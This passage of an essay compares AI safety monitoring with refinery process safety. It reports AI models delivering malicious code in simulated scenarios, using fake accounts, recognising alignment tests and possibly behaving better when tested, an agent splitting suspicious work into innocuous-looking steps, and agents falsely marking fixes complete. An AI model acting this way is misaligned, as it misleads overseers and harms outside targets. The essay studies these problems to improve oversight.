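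These examples support measuring whether safety work keeps up, because an overdue correction means much the same thing whichever model is in use. Developers could also borrow a rule from drilling and refining, where a change to critical equipment is supposed to require a new risk assessment. They would then reassess the test environments, the monitoring and the indicators themselves for each new model.

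The people who do the work at a refinery can tell a consultant that they are afraid, but agents do much of the work at an AI developer. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A staff survey may therefore miss problems in work that no employee has seen, and an agent could mark an action item as complete without fixing the fault.

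On the other hand, agents can leave a far more complete record than the refinery workers at Texas City, whose words and actions nobody could replay in full. After the July incident, AISI reviewed all 122 runs. When Anthropic widened the search for its own incidents, it used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. But records help only if someone examines them in time, and agents can make that difficult. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI agent that split suspicious work into small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong. Each agent should have a named employee who answers for its work, and a person should confirm that the most important action items are complete.

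The hardest problem is that models, unlike relief valves, may behave differently when tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5.1 may be safer, or it may have recognized the test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

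The result also depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Both sets of tests found an improvement, but someone who saw only AISI's 0.3% would have a very different idea of how much risk remained.

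More realistic tests can help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulations of coding work at an AI company that models couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Developers can also monitor models in actual use, where Mythos Preview's most worrying behavior was discovered. They should take bad behavior in a test seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, because Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real.

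Indicators about the organization avoid part of the problem, because a model that recognizes a test can't change how many days the company allowed for testing or how many safety positions are vacant. But a completed evaluation is much less useful if the model behaved well only because it recognized the test, so the second indicator should count only evaluations whose reviewers have checked for this.
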